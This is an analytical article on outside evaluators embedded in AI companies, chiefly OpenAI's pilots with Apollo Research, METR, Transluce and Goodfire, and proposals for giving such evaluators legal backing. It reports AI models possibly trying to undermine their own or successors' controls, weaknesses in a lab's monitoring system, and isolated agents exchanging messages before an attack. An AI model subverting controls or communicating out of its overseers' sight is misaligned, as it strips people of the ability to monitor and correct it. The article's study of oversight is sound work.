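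Amodei himself raises some of the objections, including that regulators often know too little to weigh complicated costs and benefits, and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He also wants protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Anthropic has reason to worry about both. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June because of a US government export order, the company said the order gave no specific details of the danger. An official who can block any model could use that power against a company he dislikes, so the law would have to require published reasons and allow a quick appeal.

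The Federal Aviation Administration relies partly on Boeing's own engineers because they know the aircraft best. An AI regulator would also be short of such knowledge, and would probably have to get it from the developers or from people who had worked closely with them.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

Outside evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its public release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that this is too late and gives evaluators too little access. Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company is using the model internally. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm. A tester who has only the finished model can't examine those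 procedures. In Apollo's view, no test of a finished model could have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

OpenAI had already piloted an outside review of its monitoring system. Between 21 July and 11 August, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine it. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, and they found several weaknesses that OpenAI says it has since fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

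In September Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to study and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it mainly protects the company if the assessors find that managers ignored a warning.

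### The four agreements

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had chosen four organisations for a first phase. METR and Apollo study dangerous behaviour in AI models. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

| Assessor | What it examines | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Two reports, with redactions |
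| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, with redactions |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A report on released models only |

Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. They can question partly trained versions of a model and read its training data, records of its reasoning and the rewards it received. But this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security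 or intellectual property reasons, but not because the material would make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It had wanted a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this assessment is "less expansive". The two organisations have agreed in principle on another test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

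Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff have access to a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They will also see safety case documents and records of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and had to approve the staff Transluce sent.

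Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. This is a serious gap, because unreleased models did much of the damage in the summer of 2026. But the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. Until now, the committee has seemed to depend heavily on the company for information. The committee, which is part-time but can halt a release, may therefore gain more from these agreements than the public does.

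Goodfire's role looks the least like an independent check. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which thezvi compares to contract work. That may well make the models safer, but a group that helps repair a model isn't ideally placed to judge the result.

### How far this is from employee-like access

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI has approved, although it may suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio.

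In an invented example, five of a company's 500 researchers know that a manager ignored a warning. An assessor who interviews 20 researchers at random has about a 19% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If all five are free to contact the assessor, and each has a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 83% (1 − 0.7^5). If they must tell the company first, and this cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one makes contact falls to about 23%. The company could therefore choose interviewees in good faith and still keep the assessor from learning about the warning.

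Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is an improvement on the July pilot, which had no such protection.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may discourage other employees from speaking frankly to the new assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he saw outside auditors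 negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors study and gives each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Some variation makes sense, since studying a training run requires different records from studying tests. But it also makes it hard to compare the four projects' findings, or to notice which questions nobody had enough access to answer. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The closest is Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, which would run for about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect release decisions.

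OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that this is only a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said the company was giving them "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also has reason to be cautious. Reuters reported in October that AI companies fear evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and METR has worked with internal information from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rules require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods, which address that risk more directly than hiding Slack messages does.

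The pilots are still worth having. OpenAI accepted them voluntarily, and Apollo's questions about training and internal use address the central problems of the summer. But the pilots don't fulfil Altman's promise, and a company can keep calling the access it grants a first phase for as long as it likes. The terms of the second phase will be better evidence of what OpenAI is willing to show.

### What Anthropic has done

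Anthropic made its pledge first. The best public evidence of outside evaluation at the company is METR's review of how quickly its models are improving. METR examined internal data, interviewed staff, and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. The finding was not reassuring, and it became public around the time Anthropic was selling shares.

The review also examined the pace of research, which affects when to train the next model and how much time safety staff have. A test of one finished model would miss this. But one review does not give evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic's pledge still needs public terms as specific as Transluce's, so that outsiders can see whom the evaluators may interview, what the company may remove from their reports and how long they may stay.

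### Giving inside evaluators legal backing

The events before the Hugging Face attack show what each check could have contributed. California would have received a periodic summary of OpenAI's assessment of internal use, and perhaps an incident report after the attack. Neither would necessarily have covered the messages that isolated agents were exchanging in May. An evaluator with free access to staff and records might have heard about the messages and realised what they meant. But she would have had no power to stop the tests, and OpenAI could have ended her contract.

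Meta's privacy order legally requires the company to let an outside assessor examine it from inside, and Meta can't remove the assessor at will. Regulators obtained the order only after accusing Meta of breaking an earlier one, but its design could also work for AI safety. Amodei has proposed something similar. He wants government regulation to include evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies.

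A law of this kind could give evaluators the right to read safety cases and incident records, talk privately with any employee, and send an unredacted report to the regulator. Companies could still redact trade secrets from the public version. The regulator could also choose, or at least approve, the evaluators, so that a developer couldn't replace a strict one with a more lenient one.

Reviews can also follow a regular schedule instead of being tied to launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed companies as a whole, with access to their most capable internal models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. A regular date makes it harder for a company to rush the evaluators to meet a launch deadline, and the review also covers models that never reach the public. The companies still had to approve METR's disclosure of confidential information,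 one of the terms a law could change.

Evaluators need enough time and people, as well as access. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Even with access to all of a company's records, a team that small could overlook a crucial message.
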